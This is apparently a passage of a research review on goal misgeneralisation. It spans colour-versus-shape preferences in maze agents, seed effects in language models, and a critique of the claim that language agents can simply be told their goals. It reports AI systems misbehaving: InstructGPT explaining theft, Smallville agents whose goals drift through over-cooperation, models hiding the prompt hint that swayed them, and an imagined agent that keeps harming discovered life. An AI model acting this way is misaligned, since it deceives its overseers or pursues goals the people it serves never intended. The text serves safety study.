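They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and testing each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, as if they ignored blue. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were single-channel colours, but strongly favoured purple lines. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

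A search of 512 agents will turn up some oddities by chance. One agent appeared to have circular preferences among cyan, yellow and purple, but these were all between 45% and 50%, so the pattern was almost certainly a statistical accident. Chance can't produce a strong preference like Agent-439's, however, because with 1,000 levels per test the standard error is at most about 1.6 percentage points. Watching Agent-439 collect white lines would not have revealed that preference.

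### Shape over colour in a different maze

Brown and Young varied the training goal as well as the test. Their 12 possible goal objects combine three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Each maze is 8 × 8 squares, and the agent sees each square as a block of 16 × 16 pixels. It gets +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other move.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps, then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 agents with two stages of training. Other agents, trained with a distractor in the maze (an object that earned no reward), brought the total to 298. For the tests, they added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced each pair in 100 mazes.

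Nothing in training required an agent's choices among these pairs to be consistent. To see whether they were, the researchers gave each object a score $V$ for each agent and assumed that the agent prefers object A to object B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(V_A - V_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If this holds, 24 scores can summarise all 276 choices. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. They predicted the preferred object correctly 89.73% of the time, leaving out pairs where the agent was nearly indifferent. The resemblance to the 89% in the original experiment is a coincidence. The predictions would have been much less accurate if the agent's responses to unfamiliar objects had been scattered and contradictory.

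Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how strongly an agent prefers that feature. Among the 12 agents with one stage of training, shape generally mattered more than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, probably because the walls of the maze are also black. There were exceptions, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, which strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. The agent trained on a red cross, by contrast, strongly preferred crosses to red things.

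### Goals from earlier training

A second stage of training did not erase the goal of the first. Brown and Young describe an agent that learnt to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. It came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, neither of which the second stage rewarded. They found the same pattern across their two-stage agents by comparing each with agents whose training differed only in that the first goal lacked the feature being tested.

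When the two goals shared a feature, the earlier goal also affected what the agent learnt next. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross ended up valuing red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. It could already find red crosses by looking for red, so it had less reason to learn the shape. The researchers saw no strong effect of training order when the goals had no feature in common.

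### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young try to predict these preferences with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

Each object becomes a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross". The ten simulated numbers form a list $w$, and a table $S$, the saliency matrix, converts them into values for the features. The value of an object is

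$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w,$$

which is just the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the method predicts that the agent reaches $a$ with probability $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}+1)$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

To simulate a stage of training with goal $g$ and no distractor, the method sets $p=\sigma(v_g)$, the probability of reaching the goal, and adjusts $w$ in 100 small steps so as to increase

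$$J = p + \tau h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The first term favours reaching the goal. The second, weighted by $\tau$, favours some randomness, which allows for agents that don't always succeed. The method represents an agent's history by starting a second stage of training from the $w$ that the first stage produced.

An outer loop compares the predictions with what the real agents did and adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$. All 298 agents share these parameters, which are 57 numbers in total.

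The direction of each step follows from the gradient of $J$:

$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v_g)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi_g.$$

So $w$ always moves along $S^{T}\phi_g$, and it stops moving when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If the simulation runs until then, a stage of training changes the value of any other object or feature $x$ by

$$\Delta v_x = \frac{\phi_x\cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}{\phi_g\cdot SS^{T}\phi_g}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_g\right),$$

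where $v_g$ is the goal's value at the start of the stage. The fraction measures how similar $x$ is to the goal, and the bracket measures how much the agent still has to learn about it.

In the fitted $SS^{T}$, red has a strength of 4.516, cross 8.882 and diamond 3.500. The interaction is −0.414 between red and cross, +0.352 between red and diamond and −0.792 between cross and diamond. For a red cross, the denominator is 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.57, so cross receives (8.882 − 0.414)/12.57, or 67%, of the value and red receives 33%. The two-weight model of a classifier divided its output between colour and shape in much the same way, with the squared sizes of the signals in place of the entries of $SS^{T}$.

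The next table applies the calculation to four training histories and gives each feature's final value as a share of $1/\tau$. For simplicity, all values start at zero, although the fitted starting value is slightly negative.

| Feature | Red diamond only | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross | Red cross, then red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Diamond | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
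| Cross | −0.14 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The first column reproduces the exception, since an agent trained on a red diamond values red more than diamonds. In the third column, the diamond keeps nearly all its value through a second stage that never rewards it. The cross ends up with 0.25 instead of 0.67 because red already accounted for part of the red cross's value. Reversing the order of the stages more than doubles the value of the cross. The researchers note that psychologists have long described similar effects in animal conditioning, where an animal that already relies on one signal learns less about a second signal that accompanies it.

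### How well the method predicts

Brown and Young measure the error as the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero when the two agree exactly. Guessing all three outcomes with equal probability gives an error of 0.368, and their method gives 0.151. Fitting separate values for colour and shape directly to each agent's own choices still leaves an error of 0.125, so no method that adds up such values could do better than that. Their most impressive result is probably the prediction for agents with two stages of training. They fitted the method only to agents with one stage, yet the error was 0.185, against 0.378 for guessing.

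A version of the method that ignores everything except the last stage of training has an error of 0.204, so an agent's history clearly matters. But a version that is given both goals and ignores their order has an error of 0.153, almost as good as the full method. Order has a real effect but accounts for little of the overall variation, and the researchers concede that their method may not fully capture this effect.

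The measured accuracy of the predictions also depends on whether failures to reach either object count as an outcome. The method identifies the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut cases when they count and 79.0% when they are excluded. Some of the higher figure therefore comes from predicting how often an agent reaches either object.

The method also needs behavioural data from many trained agents before it can predict how another will behave. No agent was trained towards a green goal, for example, so the saliency of green is estimated from how agents responded to green objects in the tests and to green distractors in training. All the agents used PPO with one type of network in one kind of maze, and none had more than two stages of training. The assumption that an object's value is the sum of its parts suits objects made of one colour and one shape, but may fail for goals with more structure.

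A more serious limit is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. The 100 agents that disagreed about green lines despite identical training show how much the seed can affect behaviour. Averages over many agents should still be fairly reliable, and the researchers argue that the symmetries among their training setups partly substitute for extra seeds. Results from single agents, such as the red-diamond agent, should be treated with more caution, although the fitted values for red and diamond are consistent with that agent's result.

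### Why the two studies may disagree

Nobody has run the two designs side by side, so any explanation of the difference is conjecture. The table lists the design differences that seem most likely to matter.

| | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Image given to the agent | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 pixels |
| Training goals | Yellow, red or white line | 12 combinations of colour and shape |
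| Channels at 255 in the goal's colour | Two for yellow, one for red, three for white | One for red or blue, none for black |
| Background | Textures, black or grey | Black walls on a floor that is not black |
| Agents for each training setup | 100 or 512 | One |

Low resolution is an obvious possible explanation for the agents' behaviour in the original experiment, where a line often occupied only a pixel or two, or none. It explains much less about the simplified maze, where a square is about 13 pixels wide, not far from the 16 in Brown and Young's maze.

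The background looks like a more promising explanation. A red line on a black background doesn't appear in the green channel, so an agent that relies on that channel can't recognise its shape. The floor in Brown and Young's maze can't be black, because agents learnt to find black objects on it. If it is light in all three channels, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as the same dark cross in the green channel. An agent that learnt from that channel would recognise a cross in either colour, which would look like a preference for shape. Changing only the colour of the floor in either maze would test this directly.

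The choice of features matters too. "Shape over colour" is an average over four shapes and three colours, and one of those colours, black, is at a disadvantage because the walls are also black. The fitted strengths average 6.2 for the four training shapes and 3.6 for the three colours, or 4.7 for the colours without black. Red and blue are both stronger than the diamond, so if Brown and Young had used only diamonds, they might have reported that colour beats shape. A thin line may be a weak feature in the same way.

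### Whether large models behave like this

Small networks trained from scratch on coloured mazes are very different from the large models that companies now deploy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that real images rarely contain pure one-channel or two-channel colours, so the colour-channel result may be relevant only to toy problems. That seems right, since a finding about red, green and blue inputs gives no reason to expect any particular preference in a system that reads text. The case for wider relevance has to rest on the dependence on random seeds and the persistence of earlier goals, and there is now some evidence of both in language models.

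*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 training runs of BERT, an early language model, on the same task. The runs performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but on one category of out-of-distribution sentences their accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) describe a closer parallel to the mazes in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well, one based on grammatical structure and the other only on word order. On test sentences that separate the rules, a model that follows the structural rule scores 100% and one that follows word order scores 0%. They trained each setup with 80 seeds, and most of the other training sentences favoured the structural rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, which suggests that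 they had learnt neither rule properly. Increasing capacity to six layers split the models into two distinct groups, with most scoring 100% but some scoring 0%.

Increasing a model's size can also remove such a split. Zhao and colleagues reset part of the language model Qwen2.5 and retrained it with 80 seeds on text that was 10% multiple-choice questions. The copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into those that relearnt how to answer in the right format and those that did not. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters consistently performed around or above random guessing.

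The evidence that the random seed matters is weaker for much larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters to write insecure code and checked whether they became harmful on unrelated questions. Two became significantly more harmful with both of the seeds tested, and three with only one. But a statistically significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with the other do not establish that the two runs differ. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the three, became more harmful with both seeds, by 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale, and only the larger change was significant.

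The cost of training is the main obstacle to better evidence. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten complete training runs of a language model at each of five sizes, which is many by the field's standards. But if one run in 500 behaves like Agent-439, ten runs have only about a 2% chance of including one.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a language model to respond to an irrelevant feature, as it did the maze agents. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained language agents on factual questions, where web search helps, and mathematical problems, where running code helps. In one experiment, every factual question carried a meaningless tag that looked like a web index number. When the researchers put the tag on simple mathematical problems, the agent ran a web search on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without it. Tags attached to the mathematical problems in training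 had little comparable effect on the use of code. The agents had improved at factual questions but hardly at all at mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent picks up a false cue for a tool only once it has learnt to use that tool well. If that holds more widely, making agents more competent will not prevent this kind of error.

Language models can also keep an earlier preference through later training, depending on the training method. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers that leaned to varying degrees towards one American political party or the other, then retrained them on different mixtures of answers from the two sides. When the retraining used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, a roughly balanced mixture removed the earlier leaning however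 strong it was. When it used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a balanced mixture changed the leaning little, and returning the most partisan models to neutral took a clear majority of answers from the other side. Some models whose training included a form of reinforcement learning did not return to neutral with any mixture.

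## The argument that an agent can simply be told

The maze agents could not take a sentence as input, but agents built on large language models can. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue that this matters in the case of the yellow gem and the red line, because "you can just tell a language agent whether to care about color or shape". They add that even if the two features always coincide in the agent's first environment, the agent can work out which one is the goal by reasoning in natural language.

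That last remark might mean that the agent could work out the goal without being told. It would then rely on common sense about what people usually want, which is itself an inductive bias, though probably a better one than a preference for bright pixels. But common sense is little help with lines and gems in a maze. The claim that the agent can be told the goal is more promising. The paper supports it with examples and general reasoning, but reports no experiment on colour and shape.

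### The language agents of 2023

A language agent acts by repeatedly calling a large language model, and it stores its goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex. The agent also has files of sentences that play the roles of beliefs, desires, plans and observations, and a conventional program that controls which sentences the model receives and how its answers are used.

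Their main example is *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated town called Smallville with 25 characters, all run by the model gpt3.5-turbo. Each character starts as a paragraph of description, which the program splits into separate memories. Goals enter the same way. Isabella Rodriguez, who works in a café, starts with a written intention to hold a Valentine's Day party.

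Everything a character observes goes into a list called the memory stream. The list soon becomes too long for the model to read, so the program gives each memory a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory, which leaves 0.89 after a day. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms. Relevance measures how similar the memory is to the current situation. The program rescales all three to between 0 and 1, adds them, and puts the highest-scoring memories into the model's prompt.

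Two or three times a day, the program also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, and stores these with the other memories. The model plans each day in five to eight broad steps, then divides them into hour-long blocks and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. At every time step, it decides whether the character should keep to the plan or react to something new. Ordinary path-finding software then walks the character to its destination.

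The model's weights stay fixed, so anything a character learns is stored as text, and a person can give it a new goal by adding a sentence. Users of Smallville could do this by speaking as a character's "inner voice". When a user told John Lin this way that he was going to run for election, he decided to run and told his wife and son. Isabella's party also took place. Twelve other characters heard about it and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited other commitments and four said they were interested but never planned to go.

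The model also receives its surroundings as text, such as "there is a stove in the kitchen". A Smallville version of the maze test might report a red diagonal line to the north and a yellow gem to the east. That description already puts colour and shape into separate words, which makes the task much easier than it was for an agent that saw only pixels. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect models that accept images to extend the design to the physical world. Such a model would have to recognise the shape itself, and it couldn't follow an instruction to go to a thin line that it can't make out.

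### The four premises

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not set out their argument step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Expression: language can name one of two features that have always occurred together.
2. Understanding: the agent takes the words as the speaker means them, including in situations where the features come apart.
3. Guidance: the agent's behaviour follows the instruction.
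4. Sufficiency: once the agent follows the instruction, nothing that matters is left to its inductive biases.

On understanding, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that a goal stated in natural language has a clear interpretation in many contexts, including out-of-distribution ones. For guidance, they rely mainly on the architecture, which they say enforces the roles of the stored beliefs and desires. They also argue that the language model would find it hard to promote goals of its own, because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent and people could read any plan it stored in the agent's memory.

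Whether they need sufficiency depends on which of their claims we consider. When they discuss goal misgeneralisation, they say that language agents make people "less reliant on their inductive biases", which allows some reliance to remain. Later, they say that telling agents what to do "effectively eliminates worries about reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization". The table shows what these two claims and the intermediate claim about colour and shape each require.

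| Claim | Expression | Understanding | Guidance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely less on the agent's biases | Needed | Better than chance | Some effect on behaviour | Not needed |
| Telling the agent settles colour against shape | Needed | Needed for these two features | Needed when the two features separate | Not needed |
| Worries about goal misgeneralisation disappear | Needed for every feature that matters | Needed for every goal | Needed in every situation | Needed |

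The claim in the top row is easy to satisfy. If an agent went to the gem 89% of the time without an instruction and 70% of the time when told to "reach the line", people would be relying less on its biases, but few designers would be happy with it.

The paper's risk estimates seem to require something closer to the bottom row. They start from an earlier estimate by Carlsmith, which implies about a 10% chance that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe by losing control of artificial general intelligence, if someone builds it. One factor in that estimate is the probability that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cut this probability from 0.4 to 0.04 in one calculation and to 0.2 in another. With their other adjustments, the overall risk falls to 0.05% or 1.9%. They present the figures as illustrations, and the cuts also reflect their arguments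 about reward misspecification and interpretability. Still, it's hard to see how a modest reduction in reliance on bias could justify a tenfold cut.

Two of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples count against the strongest claim. In one, a language agent running a mining submarine, out of contact with humans, discovers an unknown form of intelligent life that its mining harms. They concede that there is a real danger the agent would keep mining, and that this could be a form of goal misgeneralisation, but reply that a human might behave just as badly. That is a fair point about relative risk, but telling the agent its goal is still not sufficient in this case, because the instruction to extract minerals did not cover what the agent found.

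The other example, which they take from Shah and colleagues, is InstructGPT, a language model that its developers trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions. It also explained how to steal without getting caught, as if it had learnt to help regardless of harm. A language agent is built around a model of this kind, so its behaviour may depend on how the model generalised from its training, which took place before anyone wrote the agent's goal.

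### Why language can separate the features

Expression is the most secure of the four premises. In the training mazes, "yellow thing" and "line" applied to the same objects. Philosophers call such terms coextensive, and their stock example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". The two phrases may apply to all the same animals, but they differ in meaning. Only one of them would apply to an animal with just one of the organs, and people can discuss such an animal whether or not it exists.

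An instruction can refer to a maze that the agent has never seen, as in "go to the line, even if it is red and there is something yellow nearby". A designer can't do this with reward alone, because the agent receives a reward only for something that happens. The sentence "reach lines of any colour and nothing else" matches only one of the eight reward functions that fit the training, (10, 10, 0, 0), and the designer can single it out this way without building a maze with a red line.

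A critic might object that an agent's words could be as entangled as the features. An agent that had learnt "yellow" and "line" only from mazes with yellow lines would have no basis for telling the words apart. But a language model has learnt them from a great deal of text about yellow flowers, yellow cars, red lines and dotted lines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini specify that colour and shape might be perfectly correlated in the agent's *initial environment*, not in everything the model has learnt from.

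But speakers can only rule out the rival goals they have thought of. Some of the simplified maze agents seemed to find their goal through the green channel of the image. A designer could tell an agent in English to ignore that channel, but few would have thought to do so before seeing the results. This counts against the claim that telling the agent is enough, but not against the claim that language can express the intended goal.

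Goodman's puzzle about "grue" also applies to instructions. Every use of the word "line" that a model has encountered is compatible with a strange meaning on which the word will apply to gems from next year. Neither the speaker nor the English sentence means that, so the instruction still expresses the intended goal. But to understand it, the agent has to extend the word to new cases as English speakers do, which requires an inductive bias that matches theirs. Understanding the instruction therefore depends on bias too, even though the instruction is meant to reduce that dependence. Language models have at least had far more evidence about how people use "line" than the maze agent had about its goal.

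### Reward as a coarse language

Giulio Starace's master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, gives a version of the expression premise in terms of information. A requester who wants an actor to carry out a task sends it a message $Z$, which can be a sentence, a demonstration, a logical formula or a reward. The actor's policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, Z)$, the probability of action $a$ given the situation $s$ and the message. On this view, reward and English are two languages for specifying tasks, and one can ask how much of the task each conveys.

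Starace measures this with entropy, the average uncertainty about which of several possibilities is the actual one:

$$H(N) = -\sum_n p(n)\log_2 p(n)$$

Here $N$ is the notion that the requester has in mind. If colour and shape are equally likely to be the goal, $H(N)$ is 1 bit. Putting a notion into words usually compresses it. Some compression is intrinsic to the language, which may lack a way to express negation, for example. Some is extrinsic, as when a speaker chooses to say "go to the block" and leaves out which muscles to move. If the compression goes too far, several tasks end up with the same expression, and the actor may pursue the wrong one. Starace expects reward to compress more than natural language does, given the same engineering effort:

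$$H(N_{\text{reward}}) < H(N_{\text{language}}) \le H(N)$$

The basic idea fits the maze well, since +10 for a yellow line expresses both goals. But the inequality is not quite right, because entropy also counts differences in wording. Suppose the two goals are equally likely and the speaker has two equally likely ways of expressing each. The four possible sentences are then equally likely and have an entropy of 2 bits, although there is only 1 bit to convey, so the right-hand part of the inequality fails. Starace's framework permits this case because it allows a notion to have several expressions.

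A better measure is mutual information, the amount by which a message $M$ reduces uncertainty about the task:

$$I(N;M) = H(N) - H(N \mid M)$$

This can never exceed $H(N)$, however many synonyms the language has. Between two equally likely goals, a reward for reaching a yellow line conveys 0 bits, and a sentence that names the shape conveys 1 bit to an agent that fully understands it. The corrected inequality is then 0 < 1 ≤ 1.

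But this result depends on the particular messages. An ideal learner would also get the whole bit from a single reward for reaching a red line, and would get nothing from the sentence "reach the yellow line". The two designers' reward functions do differ, and the agent misses the difference only because of which objects its training mazes contain. Starace, by contrast, holds that reward is coarse partly because it is a single number.

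The assumption of equal effort is harder to defend. Writing a sentence is quicker than building new levels, but someone must first produce an agent that understands English, and for a language model that includes training on an enormous amount of text. If this work counts, telling the agent takes far more effort. One can reply that developers do this work once and then use the model for any number of goals, so the effort per goal becomes small. That seems right for a company with a general-purpose model. A designer with one maze, one goal and no language model would do better to add some red lines. Rewards may also take less effort for goals that people can score more easily than describe, such as a natural-looking walk.

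Starace offers the inequality as an expectation and claims no strong confidence in it. He also tested the general idea in experiments with agents trained on instructions. His definition of goal misgeneralisation is useful whether or not the inequality holds. An agent misgeneralises if, after a request for goal $c_1$, it does better on some other goal $c_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_2}] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_1}]$$

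$M_c$ measures success at goal $c$, for instance how often the agent reaches the right object. An instruction states the intended goal, which the original maze experiment left unstated, so an agent that is told "reach the line" and usually goes to the gem has clearly misgeneralised. The definition does not distinguish an agent that misunderstood the instruction from one that understood it and did something else.

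### How far one sentence can shift the odds

Bayes' rule can show how understanding and bias interact. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that before hearing anything, an agent treats colour as nine times as likely as shape to be the goal. It then hears "reach the line". It would expect this sentence with probability 0.95 if shape were the goal and 0.05 if colour were. The second figure isn't zero because a speaker who cared about yellow might say "the line" loosely, as every yellow thing so far has been a line. The new odds are

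$$\frac{P(\text{colour}\mid\text{sentence})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{sentence})} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{9}{1} = \frac{9}{19},$$

so the probability of colour falls from 90% to 9/28, or about 32%. The agent still gives colour almost one chance in three after a sentence that it interprets quite reliably, because it started with a strong bias. If it had started with even odds, the same sentence would have reduced colour to 5%.

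| Probability of the sentence if shape is the goal | Probability of the sentence if colour is the goal | Probability of colour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1% |

The top row describes an agent that ignores the words. It finds the sentence equally likely under either goal, so its bias doesn't change. In the bottom row, the sentence is so clear that the initial bias hardly matters, which is close to what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini seem to have in mind.

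Repeating the sentence would not help much, because a speaker who used "the line" loosely once would probably do so again. Better wording, such as "the line, whatever its colour", would help more, because someone who cared about yellow would be very unlikely to say it. This instruction therefore belongs near the bottom of the table.

How much the remaining 32% matters depends on how the agent chooses between the two goals. An agent that always pursues the more probable goal would go to the red line every time, just as it would if the remainder were 1%. An agent that chooses in proportion to the probabilities would go to the gem in about a third of the mazes.

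Guidance can also fail because the agent updates on it incorrectly. If the agent gives the sentence only half its proper weight, as a trained network may do with other evidence, the likelihood ratio changes from 1/19 to its square root, about 1/4.4, and the probability of colour is still 67%. A real language model may not follow Bayes' rule at all. It might correctly explain what "line" means and still produce a plan that leads to the gem.

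### Whether stored sentences keep their ordinary meaning

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also posted the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, where one reader objected to the claim that an agent's architecture enforces the roles of its beliefs and desires. The reader imagined adding a small function to BabyAGI, an early language agent that keeps a queue of tasks. The function would store the opposite of every task and reverse it again when the agent retrieved it. The agent would work as before, but its queue would list the opposite of what it was going to do. The reader accepted that stored sentences would usually mean what they appear to mean, but saw no guarantee of it.

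The two philosophers replied that a particular agent's architecture fixes what its stored text does, and that someone who knows the architecture can translate the text. They said they had not meant that every architecture treats text the same way. In the altered BabyAGI, "Do not write a poem about existential risk" is how the agent stores a plan to write one. They think such a translation is enough both to read an agent's goals and to give it new ones.

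This deals with the reversed queue, since the reversal happens in a few lines of code that anyone can inspect. It is less convincing about what happens inside the language model. The code shows that "reach the line" enters the prompt, but not how the model responds to those words when a yellow gem is also present. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that the model contains many elements nobody can interpret, and compare them to the neurons of a human planner. So the architecture can deliver the instruction to the model, but whether the agent understands it and is guided by it depends on the model.

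In Smallville, this went wrong in several ways. Sometimes the program failed to deliver the relevant sentence. Park and colleagues describe a character, Tom, who remembered that he meant to discuss the election at Isabella's party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the program had retrieved only the first memory. Some characters also walked into an occupied dormitory bathroom, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. The researchers suggest calling it a "one-person bathroom", which would probably work, but someone has to notice the misunderstanding first.

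Isabella's case is more worrying for guidance. Other characters suggested events for her party that had little to do with her written interests, such as a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. Over time her interests changed, and she eventually said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions, made the characters too cooperative. If so, a bias from the model's training changed the goals in the agent's files, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

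Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider evidence that language models can be swayed in this way. Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt, such as the user's guess at an answer, could lead a model to argue for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4, and that nobody would give a language agent biased prompts. The second reply seems too hasty, because a Smallville prompt includes whatever other characters have said.

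The reader who raised the BabyAGI example agreed with another part of the paper, about agents that confuse means with ends. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, and in a test with many keys and few chests it collected keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect a language agent to take only the keys it needs. The reader tried this on GPT-4, which described taking just two keys, but only if the prompt explained that any key opens any chest and that each key works only once. This is mild support for the paper, since GPT-4 only described a choice and did not have to make one. The reader concluded that goal misgeneralisation in a language agent would seem to require ambiguity in the language, but that would follow only if agents always did what they had correctly understood.

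## Agents that learn to follow instructions through training

The simplest way to give the maze agent the instruction it lacked is to add it as another input. A *language-conditioned policy* is trained with both observations and an instruction, so its action $a$ depends on what it sees, $v$, and on the instruction, $\ell$. Such a policy may start with random weights and no knowledge of language. It then has to learn what the words mean (the premise of understanding) and to act on them (the premise of guidance) from the same rewards or demonstrations that it learns to move from. Training can leave the goal ambiguous in either of these respects, as the original reward did.

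### A word can be as ambiguous as a reward

Suppose a designer repeats the original maze training and sends the agent the made-up word "dax" in every maze. The agent earns +10 for reaching a yellow line whether "dax" means "yellow", "line" or "yellow line". The likelihood ratio between these meanings is therefore 1, as it was between the goals, so the rewards give the agent no evidence about which features of the yellow line the word refers to.

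The philosopher W. V. O. Quine posed the general problem in 1960 by imagining a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and pointing at more rabbits would not show which.

Children still learn words, and psychologists have proposed several biases to explain how. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which Ritter and colleagues found that ImageNet networks match objects by shape, lists some of them. For instance, children assume that a new word refers to a whole object rather than its parts, and they tend to extend it to other objects of the same shape. These biases work because adults mostly share them, or at least use words in ways that fit them, but an artificial agent may have different biases.

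### How agents extended the word "dax"

Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, tested how an agent extends an ambiguous word. Their agent started with random weights and learned by reinforcement in a simulated 3D room. In each episode it received a single word and saw two rotating objects in an 84 × 84 pixel RGB image. It got a reward of +10 for bumping into the object that matched the word and −10 for bumping into the other. In the main experiment it learned 56 words, including 40 for shapes and 10 for colours.

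To test for bias, the researchers taught the agent some ordinary shape and colour words along with ambiguous ones such as "dax". A shape word could refer to an object of any training colour, and a colour word to an object of any training shape. But "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent saw no other black objects and no other pencils during training. The researchers then gave it the instruction "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork. The agent had never seen a blue object or a fork before, so neither object was more familiar than the other.

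They averaged the results of 1,000 such episodes, counting +10 for the object of the right shape and −10 for the object of the right colour. An average of zero would mean no preference. The table shows how this average changed depending on which other words the agent was learning.

| Shape words taught | Colour words taught | How the agent extended "dax" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Strongly by colour |
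| 8 | 8 | By colour |
| 20 | 0 | By shape |

The outer rows are what we would expect if the agent treats a new word like the words it already knows. The middle row is more informative, because eight words of each kind give no reason to prefer either reading, and the agent still chose colour. Hill and colleagues suggest the familiar explanation that the image encodes colour directly. In a modified version of the agent, colour words activated the early layers of the vision module more and shape words activated the later layers more, which fits this explanation. So adding a word to the input did not remove the preference for colour, and only a vocabulary made up entirely of shape words reversed it.

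Hill and colleagues also use the result to explain why networks trained on ImageNet prefer shape. They attribute the preference to the labels rather than the type of network, because ImageNet has many more categories based on shape than on colour. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) supports this account. It reports that simple networks can learn a shape bias from fairly few categories and examples. Across 20 networks, the bias and early vocabulary developed together, as they do in toddlers.

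The size of these effects is uncertain. Hill and colleagues trained 16 copies of each agent with different settings and report the best five, so the curves describe agents that learned well. The only condition with a clear shape bias also had more words than the others. Still, the direction of the change matters more here than its size, and it means that a designer can't tell how an agent will interpret a new word without knowing what else it has learned.

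### Why a varied vocabulary breaks the tie

The ordinary words in this experiment caused no such trouble. The agent heard "pencil" (in the main experiment) with pencils of many colours, so only the shape stayed constant. If a word names a single feature, and $F(o)$ is the set of features of object $o$, then the possible meanings of a word $w$ are the features common to every object that earned a reward under it:

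$$M(w) = \bigcap_{o \in O_w} F(o),$$

where $O_w$ is the set of those objects. For a word that only ever accompanies yellow lines, $M(w)$ is {yellow, line}, however many yellow lines the agent has seen.

Suppose the designer now trains the maze agent on three phrases, "yellow line", "red line" and "yellow gem", and rewards it whenever it reaches the object described.

| Word | Objects rewarded | Features they share |
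|---|---|---|
| "yellow" | Yellow line, yellow gem | Yellow |
| "line" | Yellow line, red line | Line |
| "red" | Red line | Red, line |
| "gem" | Yellow gem | Yellow, gem |

"Yellow" and "line" now have one possible meaning each. "Red" and "gem" do too if the agent assumes that different words have different meanings. All three phrases are necessary, because with only "red line" and "yellow gem" each word would occur with a single object and stay ambiguous. The agent can also learn from wrong choices. If it loses points for touching a black fork when it hears "dax", then "dax" doesn't mean black. Hill and colleagues kept their word ambiguous by making sure this never happened in training.

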